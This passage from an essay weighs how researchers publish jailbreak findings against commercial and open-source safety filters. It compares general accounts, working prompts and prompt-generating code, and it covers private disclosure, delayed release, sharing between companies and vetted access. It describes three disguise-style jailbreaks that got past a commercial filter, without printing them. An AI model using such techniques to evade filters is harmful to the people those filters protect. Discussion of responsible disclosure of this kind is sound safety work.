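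There may be so many minor papers partly because researchers are deterred from riskier tests. A researcher who fears losing an account has good reason to test an old open-weight model with harmless-looking requests instead of a well-defended commercial model with dangerous ones. If so, better legal protection could improve the quality of jailbreak papers more than a rule against publishing them would.

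### What defenders need and what science needs

Rando's advice and Sangfor's experience can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The three new jailbreak techniques that Ming and colleagues describe in detail disguised familiar requests in new ways. Rando finds this kind of variation uninteresting, yet all three techniques got past a commercial filter. Scientists may learn nothing from a variation that still gets past a filter built without examples of it. The company doesn't need a paper about the variation, but it does need examples quickly.

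Scientists need to know what the finder discovered, how, and whether others can reproduce the result. This does not always require releasing the working attack on the day of publication. The table shows who benefits from each kind of material.

| What the finder releases | A company defending a model | Other researchers | A low-skill user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general account of the weakness | Can recognise many attacks of that type | Can judge whether the finding is new, but can hardly check it | Gains little without an AI agent able to build the attack |
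| A few working prompts | Can train a filter to block the type | Can repeat the test on the same model | Can paste them |
| Code that produces new prompts | Can test its own fix against variations | Can check the success rate and try other models and defences | Can run it, and may get new prompts after a fix |

A company gains just as much from the material in the first two rows if the finder sends it privately. Peng and colleagues assume that the company spots the first examples by monitoring its own users, so their method does not depend on publication. The argument for publication is stronger for defenders whom the finder cannot reach. More than a third of the companies in Piao and colleagues' audit had no way to receive a report. Makers of small filters and businesses that run their own copies of a model may also have no contact with the people who find jailbreaks.

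### Middle courses

Researchers and companies have tried several compromises but have published little about the results. The simplest is to withhold the code, which does little to stop someone whose AI agent can rebuild the attack from the paper. But delaying its release by even a few weeks could keep a ready-made tool from low-skill users until companies have updated their filters.

Ming and colleagues instead updated Sangfor's filter before releasing test sets for the six threats they describe. This protected Sangfor's customers, but most of the open-source filters in the comparison scored far lower on the same tests. Unless the makers of those filters also had advance notice, the people running them got the examples at the same time as attackers.

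Piet and colleagues released their whole collection at once, arguing that the jailbreaks were already public. That argument is reasonable for prompts from 2023, because companies had probably blocked most of them by the time of the release. It would be weaker for recent prompts, because picking out the ones that work saves an attacker effort even when every prompt is already online.

AI companies could also share known attacks with each other, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare to makers of self-driving cars sharing crash data. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already allows this, but outsiders can't tell how well it works.

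Giving vetted researchers access comes closest to meeting both needs, since it lets independent people check an attack without releasing it to everyone. FAR.AI offers the full text of its *AI Security Leaderboard* on these terms. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. If those who decide favour established names, as researchers say companies' access programmes do, a student or independent tester with a good idea for a defence may wait longest for the details.
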